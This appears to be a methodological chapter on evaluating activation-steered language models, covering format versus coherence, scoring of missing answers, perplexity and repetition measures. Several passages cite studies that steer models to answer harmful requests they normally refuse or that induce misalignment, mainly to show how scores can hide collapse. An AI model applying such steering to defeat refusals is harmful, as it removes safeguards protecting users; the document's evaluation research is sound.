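Coherent off-format replies should be divided further into four types. Some contain a *recoverable answer*, which a reader can identify even though the reply breaks the required format, as in "I would take the 50 euros today". Others are refusals, where the model declines the task, or abstentions, where it says it doesn't know or has no preference. The rest are about another subject, such as how to ride a bicycle.

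Evaluations should count abstentions separately, because steering can change them a lot without making more answers correct. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, asked three models 4,000 factual questions, allowed "I don't know" as an answer, and sorted the replies into correct, wrong and abstaining. Steering towards "unknown" raised abstentions in the three models by 44, 30 and 18 percentage points on questions that the model had answered wrongly and inconsistently over repeated samples, but by only 5, 4 and 2 points on questions where it had kept giving the same wrong answer. A random vector with the same side effect on ordinary text raised abstentions on the inconsistent errors by 7, 9 and 1 points, so most of the effect came from the chosen direction.

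A score that only marks answers right or wrong would not show this change, because "I don't know" scores zero, just as a wrong answer does. It would show only the drawback, that 7%, 3% and 1% of the correct answers also became abstentions.

These abstentions were in format because the prompt allowed "I don't know", but the same words would be off format under a prompt that demands a letter. It therefore makes sense to ask whether a reply chooses, declines or changes the subject, regardless of its format.

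### How scores confuse the failures

Broken text can pass a format check. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) studied conflicts between the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, and the user's message. For example, one might contain an instruction to write in the present tense and the other an instruction to write in the past tense. A program determined which instruction each reply followed. Llama 3.1 8B usually obeyed the user, so they steered it towards the system prompt on four such conflicts and generated 768 replies for each setting. In one setting, the program counted 27.6% of the replies as following the system prompt, although 98.3% of the replies were repetition loops. Only about 13 replies were not loops, so at least 199 of the roughly 212 replies counted as successes were loops.

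Loops can pass because some checks test only for the absence of a feature. The tense checker mainly counts past-tense verbs and treats a reply with none as present tense, so a loop of nouns would pass as present tense.

The tense checker also passed a reply with a subtler fault. The system prompt required the present tense, the user required the past tense, and the question was how to save money on a tight budget. Steered with a more effective vector at α = 5, the model answered in the future tense that the user would not be able to find any practical ways to save, "for you have long since stopped being able to afford the luxuries". The checker counted this as a success for the present tense. The reply is grammatical and its sentences are consistent with one another, but it lists things the user will never do instead of giving advice. By the definitions used here, it is coherent but off format,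 and it fails the task.

Another steered reply met its format rule but was still worse than the unsteered reply. The system prompt required the opening word "Hello", while the user wanted "Greetings". The steered model began with "Hello", said it couldn't engage in conversation, and then explained photosynthesis in much less detail than it had without steering. The checker was right about the opening word but did not assess the explanation.

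Balp-Straffon and colleagues responded to the loops by adding a quality label to each reply, also assigned by rules. If S is the set of replies that follow the system prompt and G is the set of replies with intact text, their corrected score is

$$\text{genuine compliance} = \frac{|S \cap G|}{|G|}$$

On this score, the best vector raised compliance from 0.132 to 0.530 at α = 7. The correction removes loops from both the count of successes and the denominator. In the setting with 98.3% loops, the score would describe at most 13 replies, so readers also need to know what share of the text was intact. Rules that detect repetition may also miss a fluent reply whose meaning has shifted. Balp-Straffon and colleagues also inspected high-scoring settings by hand.

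A score for the target behaviour can hide a collapse by giving it the same grade as a refusal. Vogels, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *In-Distribution Steering*, tried to make six models answer harmful requests that they would normally refuse, and GPT-4.1 judged whether the replies showed the intended behaviour. If A is the share of replies that show it without steering and Ā is the share with steering, their score is

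$$\text{SPI} = \begin{cases} \dfrac{\bar{A} - A}{1 - A} & \text{if } \bar{A} > A \\[2ex] \dfrac{\bar{A} - A}{A} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A refusal and a collapsed reply both fail to answer the request, so neither adds to Ā. With MERA, a method that adjusts the steering strength at every token, two Llama models scored −1.00, meaning practically no steered reply showed the behaviour. Collapse is a likelier explanation than universal refusal, because their text had an average perplexity of 13.6 and 27.5, compared with 5.8 and 5.0 under a plain vector of fixed strength. In a printed example, Gemma 2 2B steered with MERA began "Here are some common" and then produced fragments such as "amphe" and "for the". Vogels and colleagues reported perplexity next to the behaviour score, so a reader can suspect a collapse but can't tell from an average which replies were refusals.

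Accuracy also doesn't distinguish incoherent replies from fluent but wrong ones. In *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models*, Patel, Trivedi and colleagues (2026) disabled selected attention heads, the components that carry information between token positions, instead of steering. They took questions that Qwen2.5 7B answered correctly when intact but wrongly after either of two interventions. An LLM judge then separated nonsense and loops from fluent replies that lacked the necessary information. On German exam questions, incoherent replies made up 13% of the failures when they disabled heads that copy facts from the prompt, and 64% when they disabled heads that help turn such facts into the output language. A human rater agreed with the judge on only 78% of a sample of 50, but judging errors alone probably don't explain such a large difference.

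A rubric can prevent much of this confusion by listing what doesn't count as broken text. Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, needed such a rubric because they trained models to forget selected facts and wanted clear refusals as a result. Some methods damaged the text instead. One model, asked a harmless question about the letters in "Challenger", wrote "in the Answer Answer Answer". The instructions to human raters define gibberish as text that is impossible to follow as language, and exempt readable replies that are wrong or refuse to answer. Raters must also ignore capitalisation. A reply that is very hard to understand counts as gibberish even if its answer is correct. The LLM judge differed from the human raters in only 4 of 278 cases.

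Gibberish is narrower than incoherence because it excludes readable replies that contradict themselves. A coherence rubric can reuse the exemptions but also needs a criterion for whether the parts of a reply fit together.

### Hard cases

Steered text may start well and then break down, as in "A. I need the money now now now now". The answer is readable and the first-word program accepts it, but the reply is incoherent because coherence applies to the whole reply. Recording where the loop begins shows that the answer came first. A short length limit can hide the loop. Peleg and colleagues stopped generation at 50 tokens in their tests of factual questions because the correct answers were only one to four words long, so a loop that would have begun at the sixtieth token would not appear in the output.

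A steered concept can also take over a reply that remains fluent. In Lindsey's injected-thought experiment, for example, a poetry vector at high strength produced "I find poetry as a living breath", which doesn't address the question. A dust vector produced "There's a faint, almost insignificant speck of dust", as if the model could see it. A reply that continues this way throughout is coherent but about another subject.

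The ocean vector gave a more awkward result: "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The answer is clearly no, but the second sentence seems unrelated, though a generous reader might take it as a metaphor for an undisturbed mind. Raters will disagree about such replies unless the rubric includes an example. A sensible rule is to call a reply incoherent if one sentence has no plausible connection with the rest, and to record any recoverable answer separately.

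Lindsey's criterion for coherence is stricter, because it excludes hallucinations as well as garbled text, and the reply about the speck of dust would probably fail it. That is reasonable in a study of whether models report their internal states accurately. In ordinary concept steering, however, the vector is meant to bring the concept into the text. If a researcher counts every unexpected mention of the concept as incoherent, measured incoherence will rise with successful steering, partly because of the definition.

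If the prompt specifies a language, a reply in another language is off format but can still be coherent. "Ich nehme heute die 50 Euro" is a coherent German sentence with a recoverable answer, and it is off format if the prompt demands a letter or English. Programs can check the language, but the check needs some tolerance. The Spanish check that Balp-Straffon and colleagues used also accepts text that a language detector identifies as Catalan or Portuguese, presumably because the detector confuses these languages with Spanish. The coherence judge has to be able to read the language of the reply. A reply that switches languages in the middle of a sentence is coherent if a person who knows both could follow it.

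When the length limit cuts a reply off in mid-sentence, the judge should assess the text that exists without counting the cutoff as incoherence, and the program should record that the limit ended the reply. If the reply was cut off before it gave an answer, its format is undecided, because the model might have answered later. Such cases are likely under a tight limit, such as the 24 new tokens that Sadeghi and Becker allowed for an answer. Reaching a generous limit is a warning sign, because the model may be stuck in a loop that would not end on its own.

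An unfinished reasoning block needs similar treatment. Many current models write out their reasoning between special markers before they answer, and a long block can reach the token limit before the model has answered or refused. The researcher can raise the limit and regenerate the reply, or count it as unfinished. If the reasoning itself matters, a judge should assess it separately from the answer, because false starts and corrections are normal in reasoning. Some studies limit the problem in advance. Sadeghi and Becker gave Qwen's reasoning a token budget, and Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, turned off Qwen3's reasoning mode. Results without reasoning may not hold for the same model when it reasons.

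A reply that contradicts itself can still be coherent if it acknowledges the contradiction. When injected with a vector for amphitheatres, Claude Opus 4.1 first denied detecting an injected thought, then wrote "My current mental state feels like my typical amphitheaters", noted that this was odd, and changed its answer to yes. The reply is coherent because a reader can follow the correction and recover the final answer. Lindsey still didn't count such replies as successes, since the model had to report the thought before mentioning the word. The reply "I would take the 50 euros today. I would wait for the 80 euros" is incoherent and has no recoverable answer, because it makes two incompatible choices and withdraws neither.

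### A classification procedure

The following steps keep format, coherence and content apart:

1. **Save the complete reply and how it ended.** The generating program records whether the model stopped by itself, reached the length limit, or was still inside a reasoning block.
2. **Check the format by program.** The program applies the written rule to the complete final answer and returns "in format", "off format" or, if the reply ended too early, "undecided".
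3. **Judge coherence.** The judge receives the question, the options and the complete reply. It doesn't receive the instruction to answer with a letter, the result of the format check, the steering strength or the target behaviour. It decides whether a reader can follow the text and whether the parts fit together, and marks the place where the text first breaks down.
4. **Classify the content in a separate call.** The judge receives the question, options and reply again. It records which option the reply chooses, or that the reply declines, abstains, concerns another subject or gives no clear answer. It does this for every reply, including those in the right format.

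Scores for task success and the target behaviour come afterwards.

A program should check the format because the rule is exact and a program applies it consistently. Lederman and Mahowald found that their LLM judge was sometimes too permissive about whether a reply had named the right concept, and for one experiment they searched for the word itself instead. Programs make mistakes too, but a researcher can find and fix them. Balp-Straffon and colleagues revised 19 of their 41 pairs of checks after reading replies near the decision thresholds, refusals, and replies that commented on the conflicting instructions. They accepted a revision only if it improved the labels on the conflict replies without worsening those on the simple controls.

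The judge shouldn't be given the format rule when it assesses coherence, because it might mark down a sensible sentence when only a letter was allowed. The coherence score would then partly measure format. This is a precaution, and a researcher can test whether it matters by having the same replies judged with and without the instruction. The judge does need the answer options, since a bare "B" means nothing without them. It shouldn't be told the target behaviour, so that it doesn't reward or punish replies for showing it. It should rate coherence before content, so that a recognisable answer doesn't make broken text seem better than it is.

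Mixed replies need more than one mark. In the conflict tests without steering, 5.2% of the replies from Llama 3.1 8B opened like a refusal but went on to do at least part of the task, and only 1.7% were bare refusals. A search for phrases such as "I can't" would have miscounted the first group, about three quarters of the replies that opened like refusals, as unanswered. The content label should record what the reply finally does, with a separate mark for the refusal at the start. The "Hello" reply about photosynthesis would count as an answer with such a mark. A single slip in a long reply needn't make the whole reply count as incoherent, but the rubric must set a limit on broken text before anybody sees the results.

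Applied to the running example, the procedure gives these labels. The format check now covers the complete reply and accepts only "A" or "B".

| Reply | How it ended | Format | Coherence | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare letter | By itself | In format | Coherent, trivially | Chooses the 50 euros |
| Worded answer | By itself | Off format | Coherent | Chooses the 50 euros |
| Refusal | By itself | Off format | Coherent | Declines |
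| Loop | At the length limit | Off format | Incoherent | No clear answer |

The parse rate is 25%, although 75% of the replies are coherent. Two of the three coherent replies choose the earlier money, and the third makes no choice. If the researcher went back to the first-word program, it would count the loop as correctly formatted and the parse rate would double, but the coherence and content labels would stay the same.

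### One label or several scores

Some studies give each reply a single label. Lederman and Mahowald repeated Lindsey's experiment on two large open models with 821 injected concepts, and an LLM judge assigned every reply to one of five categories: coherent, garbled, denies introspection, off topic or hallucination. The judge then graded whether the coherent replies claimed to detect a thought and, if so, whether they named the right one. Because each reply has only one label, the shares add up to 100%, and a chart can show breakdown replacing sensible answers as the injection strength rises. The detection rates include replies that coherently deny any ability to introspect, so a model isn't dropped from the data for rejecting the premise.

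However, the judge can give each reply only one label, so it has to choose when a reply is both garbled and off topic. The scheme also counts off-topic replies as incoherent, although a reply about another subject may make perfect sense. A clarifying question falls into the same category, even though it addresses the prompt. The detection rate excludes all these replies along with the broken text. Lederman and Mahowald kept only strengths at which at least 5% of the replies were coherent at every layer. The rate for a single layer and strength could therefore be based on as few as about 41 of 821 replies, and those may not be typical.

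Separate scores keep more information than exclusive categories. A researcher can combine the scores into categories later, but can't tell from the label "off topic" whether the text was also incoherent. Separate scores require more judge calls, and if one call produces several scores, one score may influence the others.

The tags in the instruction-conflict study suggest a good compromise. Each reply is tagged as clean, a comment on the conflict, a refusal with content, or a bare refusal, and a separate program determines which instruction it followed. Each question therefore has its own set of mutually exclusive labels. To chart the results, a researcher can sort replies in a fixed order, removing incoherent replies first and unfinished ones second, then dividing the rest into replies in format, replies with a recoverable answer, refusals or abstentions, and replies on another subject.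 Because incoherent replies are removed first, a loop that begins with "A" counts as incoherent under any format rule.

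## Scoring the task when the required answer is missing

Scoring a task requires a rule for replies in which the scoring program can't find an answer. Researchers can drop these replies, count them as wrong, look for the answer elsewhere in the text, or make the model answer again in a form the program can read. Each choice involves an assumption about the missing answers, and the same steered model can score very differently depending on the choice.

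### One set of replies, several scores

Suppose a researcher gives a steered model 200 exam questions with four options each and asks for a single letter. A scoring program finds an answer in 120 of the replies, and 84 of those answers are correct. The score is 70% (84/120) if the researcher drops the other 80 replies, and 42% (84/200) if the researcher counts them as wrong.

Neither calculation uses any information about the 80 replies. Without that information, the researcher can give only a range. If r is the parse rate and a is the accuracy among the parsed replies, then the share of all replies that give the correct answer satisfies

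$$ra \;\le\; \text{accuracy} \;\le\; ra + (1 - r)$$

The lower bound counts every missing answer as wrong, and the upper bound counts every one as right. With r = 0.6 and a = 0.7, the range runs from 42% to 82%. Its width equals the unparsed share, so how missing answers are scored hardly matters when there are few of them. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) scored 101,977 of 102,048 replies, and excluding the other 71 could change its overall accuracy by at most 0.07 percentage points.

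Reading the 80 replies replaces the range with a number. Suppose that the classification procedure described earlier sorts them like this:

| Kind of reply | Replies | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Letter read by the program | 120 | 84 |
| Recoverable answer | 50 | 20 |
| Coherent, but no answer | 10 | none |
| Incoherent | 20 | none |

The model answered correctly in 104 replies, which is 52% of all 200 replies and 61% of the 170 that contain an answer. The 52% measures how often the model answers a question correctly, and the 61% measures its accuracy when it gives an answer. The remaining 30 replies no longer need bounds because the researcher now knows that they contain no answer, so they all fail the task.

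Some benchmarks, including *ABCD* (2026) and the exam benchmark MMLU-Pro, pick a random option when they can't find an answer. About 20 of 80 random guesses among four options would be right, so this rule would also give 52% here, but only by coincidence. A model that wrote only garbled text would score 25% under it. In *ABCD*, most models followed the format in about 98% of their replies, so the guesses made little difference, but a strongly steered model may break the format far more often.

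### Missing answers are rarely a random sample

Dropping the unparsed replies assumes that the model would have been right on those questions as often as on the others. Suppose the unsteered baseline gave a readable letter on all 200 questions and got 120 right (60%). A researcher who drops the 80 unparsed steered replies would then report that steering raised accuracy from 60% to 70%.

Suppose the unsteered model got 84 of the 120 still-readable questions right, but only 36 of the other 80. Steering then gained nothing on the readable questions. The apparent improvement comes entirely from excluding the 80 harder ones, where correct answers fell from 36 to 20. Overall accuracy fell from 60% to 52%. Comparing both models on the same 120 questions would remove the false gain but miss the loss, which is entirely in the 80 excluded questions.

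This selection effect arises whenever some questions are more likely than others to get a reply without a valid answer, even when the model isn't steered. *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (Pires, Samson and colleagues, 2025) asked 21 models whether a person who had helped, or refused to help, somebody was "good" or "bad". It averaged the valid verdicts and recorded the share of invalid ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet often declined to judge on so little information, especially when the person had not helped or the prompt did not state the costs and benefits of helping. Its average verdict on people who refuse to help therefore probably overrepresents prompts that state them. Llama 2 13B gave a verdict followed by an explanation that contained both "good" and "bad", so the program rejected an answer that a reader could have recovered.

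In steered models, the wording of the prompt can have a large effect on how many answers go missing. Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, studied the realization effect, the finding that people take different risks after a settled gain or loss than after one that is still open on paper. They steered Gemma 3 4B along a direction that separates the two situations. The model had to reply with exactly two integers, a wager from 1 to 1,000 Swiss francs and a risk preference from 1 to 5. Three other language models had written the 648 prompts, 216 each. At a strength of −50, the replies broke the format as follows:

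| Model that wrote the prompts | Replies that broke the format | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet | 106 of 216 | 49% |
| Grok | 70 of 216 | 32% |
| GPT-5.4 | 46 of 216 | 21% |

The steering vector and strength were the same in all three rows. If a researcher keeps only the 426 replies in the right format, Sonnet's prompts make up 26% of the data instead of a third, and GPT-5.4's make up 40%. The average wager could then shift because the mix of prompts changed, even if steering altered no wager.

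Walsh and Barkett reduced this risk by comparing each steered reply with the unsteered reply to the same prompt. At −50, the average wager rose by 11.80 francs among all matched replies with readable values, and by 7.22 francs among those with exactly two integers. The median change was zero in both sets, so their conclusion that steering did not reliably control risk-taking holds for either one. They trust the two-integer set more because a number taken from a malformed reply may not be the wager. Its individual readings are more trustworthy for that reason, but it also leaves out more of the prompts on which steering disturbed the model.

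Missing answers can also end an experiment early. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, steered five models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters while they reasoned step by step about two-option questions, and measured how often the final answer flipped. They planned to raise the steering strength in steps of 2 up to 20. They left out any strength with fewer than 20 parsed replies, and stopped a sweep once no reply could be parsed. Most sweeps ended early for this reason. Near the end of a curve, the flip rate may therefore describe a small and unusual group of replies that could still be parsed. They tested the comparison vectors, which had random directions, on 50 questions, so a plotted point could lack up to 60% of its answers.

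Cox and colleagues plot the parse-failure rate beside the flip rate in an appendix, so readers can see where this happens. They also noticed that flip rates under the random vectors levelled off near 50%, as expected if the model were guessing between two options.

Replies that contain the required answer may still be incoherent. At α = 12, Qwen 2.5 3B was asked whether it is appropriate to wish that you were disabled. It wrote circular sentences containing the invented word "choyevness" and ended with "The best answer is: (B)". The program extracted the letter and counted the reply as a flipped answer.

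### When to drop a reply and when to count it as wrong

Dropping invalid replies makes sense when the goal is to measure a share of valid answers. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) measured how often a misleading hint changed a model's choice. It excluded invalid replies from the denominator, because a refusal neither adopts nor resists the hint, and reported them separately. This gives a rate among valid answers, which is fine as long as readers don't mistake it for a rate among all replies.

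*Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) argues less convincingly for excluding replies that its parser failed on, because the problems lie in the model rather than in the parser. A hand check of 500 replies found that the parser failed on 1.3%. Of these failures, 47% contained contradictory answers, 31% buried the answer in very long text, and 22% were pathological output such as endless repetition. But if the model caused the problem, excluding the reply hides a failure. This changes almost nothing when only 1.3% of replies are missing, but it could change the conclusion of a steering experiment, where repetition is one of the main expected harms.

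Counting missing answers as wrong treats an answer in the wrong form as worthless. This is reasonable if another program has to use the reply and would crash on anything else. Otherwise, the score mixes whether the model answered correctly with whether it followed the format. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that a rule-based parser failed on 98.7% of replies from the 1.7-billion-parameter EuroLLM to an easy set of school science questions, and on none from the 9-billion-parameter version. If missing answers count as wrong, the smaller model could score at most 1.3%, even if all its answers were correct.

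When the score counts something undesirable, the same rule makes incoherent text look good. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) measured harmful replies to 313 harmful requests and kept incoherent replies in the denominator. At α = 3, only 63 replies passed its coherence threshold, and at α = 5 only 4 did. A model this incoherent can hardly give useful harmful advice, so a low harm rate doesn't show that it has become safer. The paper reports coherence beside the harm rate to distinguish a safer model from an incoherent one.

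A study can need two rules for handling replies without a valid letter. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026) counts these replies as incorrect on ordinary questions. It also removes the correct option from some questions to test whether models abstain, and on those it tracks these replies separately because they are neither abstentions nor choices.

### Recovering answers from the existing text

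A more lenient scoring rule changes the score without changing the model's behaviour. *Angular Steering* (Vu and Nguyen, 2025) steered models by rotating their activations to a chosen angle in a plane, instead of adding a vector, and tested every 10 degrees around the circle. The tests included TinyGSM8K, a 100-problem version of the GSM8K mathematics benchmark. Its strict score requires the answer in a set format, while its flexible score takes the last number in the reply as the answer.

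Over part of the circle, the steered Qwen2.5 3B often reached the correct answer but did not put it in the expected format, so its strict score fell well below its flexible one. The strict score alone would greatly overstate how much arithmetic ability the model lost. Formatting can't explain the whole decline, though, because the model's accuracy on the other benchmarks also dropped between 160 and 280 degrees.

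The flexible rule assumes that the last number in a reply is the answer. If the correct answer is 14, it would wrongly extract 3 from "She needs 14 eggs, which will last her 3 days" and would accept a garbled reply that happened to end in 14. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* reports a false extraction rate of only 0.9% in a hand check of 500 replies from ordinary models, but such errors probably become more common as steering gets stronger, because damaged text contains more stray numbers and letters. A parser that works on unsteered replies therefore needs a separate check on steered ones.

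Fixed patterns also miss answers that the model expresses indirectly. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) dropped an average of 17% of replies because its patterns could not find the answer or the stated confidence. It notes that some of these replies had correct content but no explicit answer. An LLM judge can recover many such answers.

For multiple-choice questions, *S³-Bench* (2026) gives the judge the question, the options and the reply, and asks it to name the option that the model chose, or to reply "None" if the choice isn't clear. The "None" option is especially useful for steered text, because without it the judge would have to pick an option even when the reply only repeats itself. The judge isn't given the correct answer, so it can't favour it, and a program can compare the letters afterwards. For open-ended questions, the judge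 gets a reference answer and is told to accept any reply that contains it, so a steered reply that gives two incompatible answers could pass.

Human marking can be used to check both rule-based parsers and LLM judges. *EuroLLM-22B* (2026) took 100 questions from each of four benchmarks, had a person mark three models' answers (1,200 in all), and compared those marks with the results from a parser and a judge. A steering study could do the same with answers sampled at several steering strengths.

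### Asking again or forcing the form

Other treatments generate new text. They no longer score the reply that the steered model gave, so they can change the behaviour being measured.

The mildest remedy is to ask again in a second turn, for example "Which letter is your final answer?" This assumes that the second answer matches the one implied by the first reply. The researcher also has to decide whether to keep steering during the second turn. With the vector still on, the second reply may fail as well, or shift further towards the target behaviour. With the vector off, the unsteered model has the steered text in its context and may correct it.

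Using another model to extract the answer carries a similar risk. In *Constrained Decoding*, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) used a task in which a model joins the last letters of several names. A 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 33.6% when it answered in plain language, and 60.7% when a 32-billion-parameter model extracted the answer from its reasoning. Much of the difference probably came from answers that string matching had missed, but the larger model could also have joined some of the letters itself.

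Researchers can instead rerun the question with a stricter instruction. In *Thinking Inertia* (2026), accuracy on open-ended tasks was lower under instructions that more often got models to give only the answer, while accuracy on yes-or-no questions changed little. This is probably because the open-ended tasks needed some written working, which the stricter instructions suppressed.

*Prefilling*, or starting the model's answer for it as Hundia and colleagues did, goes further. It can improve the measurement in unsteered models, where *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) found that it raised accuracy and brought the models' probabilities closer to how often they were right. But the prefilled text is written as if the model will answer. In the 200-reply example, prefilling would turn many of the 10 coherent replies without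 an answer, and perhaps most of the 20 incoherent ones, into answer letters.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) repeats Lindsey's injected-thought test on open models, mainly Gemma 3 27B. A model that denies detecting a thought normally doesn't name one, so its reply doesn't show whether it could have. The forced-identification condition therefore starts the model's reply with "Yes, I detect an injected thought. The thought is about" and has the model complete the sentence.

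The researchers then examined internal features that promote the answer "No" and that an injected concept normally suppresses. When they reset these features to their values without an injection, the detection rate in ordinary replies fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. The forced identification rate, measured when the report had been started for the model, fell only from 57.7% to 46.2%.

Forced identification, where the researchers supply the "Yes", is not evidence that the model detected the injected thought. Correctly naming the thought is also weak evidence of introspection, since adding a vector for bread at a late layer may just make the word "bread" more likely. The paper therefore reports detection and forced identification rates separately. It also found that a rigid format can suppress a behaviour without prefilling. When the prompt required a line of the form "Detection: Yes/No", Gemma reported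 fewer injected thoughts, but the larger Qwen3 235B did not.

*Constrained decoding* guarantees that the reply follows the required format. At each step, the program sets the probability of every token that would break the format to zero and rescales the rest. When the answer is a single letter, this gives exactly the renormalised probability from the forced-choice probe. In the earlier example where steering left an answer mass of 0.007, the constrained model would choose "A" 86% of the time, with a parse rate of 100%. Constrained decoding is therefore another way of dropping replies, since it is equivalent to discarding, within each question, every sampled reply that doesn't begin with a permitted letter.

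Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, calculate how far the constraint moves the model from its own distribution. For permitted tokens with total probability M, the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of the difference between two distributions) at that step is

$$\ln\frac{1}{M}$$

This is 0.11 when M is 0.90 and about 5 when M is 0.007. In longer formats, the values for each step add up. When one of their models had to solve 3(2x − 1) = 81 and put the answer directly into a fixed structure, it gave 27, which is the value of 2x − 1. When it wrote a free draft first, it gave the correct answer, 14. On the full GSM8K, drafting first raised the accuracy of a 1-billion-parameter model from 15.2% to 39.0%.

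Nguyen and colleagues think that people blame the constraint too much for lost accuracy. They prove that it can't lower the expected accuracy of the final answer if the prompt, the preceding reasoning and the expected format stay the same and the correct answer is allowed. Under these conditions, blocking other tokens can only raise the correct answer's probability or leave it unchanged. In their experiments, constrained models matched or beat unconstrained ones under the same conditions, and most of the apparent harm came from differences in prompts and formats. This fits the equation example, where the model did badly because it couldn't work through the problem before answering.

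Their proof is less reassuring for steering, because accuracy can rise when the constraint turns a refusal or a loop into a letter that happens to be right. The researcher then can't see what the steered model would have written without the constraint. Valid formatting can also hide a wrong answer, and *The Constraint Tax* (2026) considers this danger greatest for models below 3 billion parameters. Prefilled and constrained answers are best used as additional measurements, alongside scores for free replies to the same questions.

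### Which counts to report

Readers can calculate every score in the 200-reply example from a few counts, but they can't recover the counts from a single percentage. A paper should give them for each steering strength and for the unsteered baseline:

| Count | Unsteered | Steered |
|---|---|---|
| All replies | 200 | 200 |
| Answer read by the program | 200 | 120 |
| Correct among these | 120 | 84 |
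| Recoverable answer | 0 | 50 |
| Correct among these | 0 | 20 |
| Coherent, but no answer | 0 | 10 |
| Incoherent, no answer read | 0 | 20 |

Some steering papers already show part of this. The forced-choice charts in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) mark invalid replies as a separate grey area at every strength, so readers can see when the set of valid answers shrinks. *Genesis Steering* (2026) reports the shares of degenerate and off-topic replies beside the rate of the target behaviour, and rules out any strength at which more than 10% of replies degenerate. At α = 8, two of its vectors produced the target behaviour at similar rates (92% and 94% of replies), but 21% of the first vector's replies were degenerate, compared with none of the second's. If the shares refer to the same replies, at least 13% of the first vector's replies were both on target and degenerate,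 an overlap that only a joint success rate can measure exactly.

The paper should also report how many of the replies the program could read were incoherent, a count the "choyevness" example shows is needed, and how many replies were cut off at the length limit. For questions whose replies parsed in both runs, it should give the number correct with and without steering. If the prompts come from different sources, it should give the parse rate for each. It should list answers from a second turn, a prefilled opening or constrained decoding in separate rows, and note whether the vector was active when the model produced them.

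## Measuring fluency from the text itself

The counts above require someone to judge which replies are broken. To avoid that work, researchers often calculate fluency from the text alone. They mostly measure how predictable the text is (its perplexity) and count repeated words and phrases. Either measure can give damaged text a good score.

### Perplexity

Wuhrmann, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (2025), in *Low-Perplexity LLM-Generated Sequences and Where To Find Them*, define a token's perplexity as one divided by the probability that a language model gives the token. A token with a probability of 0.25 has a perplexity of 4, as if the model were choosing among four equally likely tokens. For a reply of T tokens to a prompt x, the cross-entropy H is the average negative log-probability, and the perplexity of the whole reply follows from it:

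$$H = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}), \qquad \text{PPL} = e^{H}$$

A reply's perplexity is the geometric mean of its tokens' perplexities, each of which is 1 divided by the token's probability. A single unusual word can therefore give a short reply a high perplexity. Suppose the four tokens of a reply have probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. Their perplexities are 2, 4, 2 and 4, which multiply to 64, and the fourth root of 64 is about 2.8. If the last token had a probability of 0.001 instead, the reply's perplexity would be 11.2. In a 40-token reply with the same pattern, one such token would raise the perplexity only from 2.8 to 3.2.

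Short texts also have high perplexity because their first words have little context. Cedro and Martens (2026), in *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations*, measured the perplexity of a six-sentence explanation of a credit decision as it grew. It was 117.9 after one sentence, 30.3 after two and 15.1 at the end. A difference in perplexity between a one-sentence reply and a six-sentence reply would therefore mostly reflect their lengths.

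Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, avoid this by scoring only the first 50 tokens of each reply. They needed this limit because strong steering towards compassion with a fixed vector lengthened replies from about 360 tokens to about 1,000. Like any short length limit, it misses loops that start later in the reply.

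### Which model does the scoring

Perplexity also depends on which model supplies the probabilities. The steered model is a poor choice because it generated the text by sampling tokens it gave high probability. If steering makes it repeat "carrot", the same steering makes it assign high probability to the repetition when it scores the text.

Herbster and colleagues score steered text using the same model with steering turned off, which measures how far the text departs from what the model normally writes. They also give the scoring model a system prompt that asks for the target behaviour, such as honesty. The score therefore mixes fluency with the target behaviour, because an evasive reply is improbable after an instruction to be honest, however well written it is. On Llama 3.3 70B, cross-entropy was lowest near the best operating point in five of six combinations of method and behaviour.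 This helps in choosing a steering strength, but it doesn't show that the text was most fluent there.

A third option is to score the text with an outside model. Macocco and colleagues scored all their text with the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 because they didn't know how each intervention changed a model's own probabilities. A single scorer puts different models on the same scale, but it will favour a model whose style resembles its own.

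The scorer's input should normally include the prompt. A bare "A" is an unlikely way to begin a text but a likely reply to a question that must be answered with a letter. Wuhrmann and colleagues collected six-token passages in which Pythia 6.9B had given every token a probability of at least 0.9. When they scored these passages again without the preceding text, some had a high perplexity, yet even those with the highest perplexity were coherent. Including the prompt has a smaller drawback, since copying from it makes a reply more predictable. About 21% of these passages repeated part of their prompt.

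For most steering experiments, a sensible default is to score the steered replies with the unsteered model or an outside model, give that model the ordinary prompt, and score unsteered replies the same way for comparison.

### Counting repetition

The *type-token ratio* is the number of different words in a text divided by the total number of words. The sentence "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot" has ten words, six of them different, so its ratio is 0.60. If a model writes it ten times, the ratio falls to 6/100, or 0.06.

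*Distinct-n* applies the same idea to n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words:

$$\text{distinct-}n = \frac{\text{number of different } n\text{-grams}}{\text{total number of } n\text{-grams}}$$

For the ten carrot sentences, distinct-2 is 7/99, or 0.07. Longer n-grams separate loops from ordinary repetition better, because ordinary text often reuses words like "the" but rarely repeats the same four-word phrase many times. Herbster and colleagues tracked repeated 4-grams over ten-turn conversations. When they steered towards compassion with a fixed vector, the share of repeated 4-grams within a reply rose from about 4% to about 18%. The share stayed stable under one of their own methods, which adjusts only the tokens whose activations lean away from the target behaviour.

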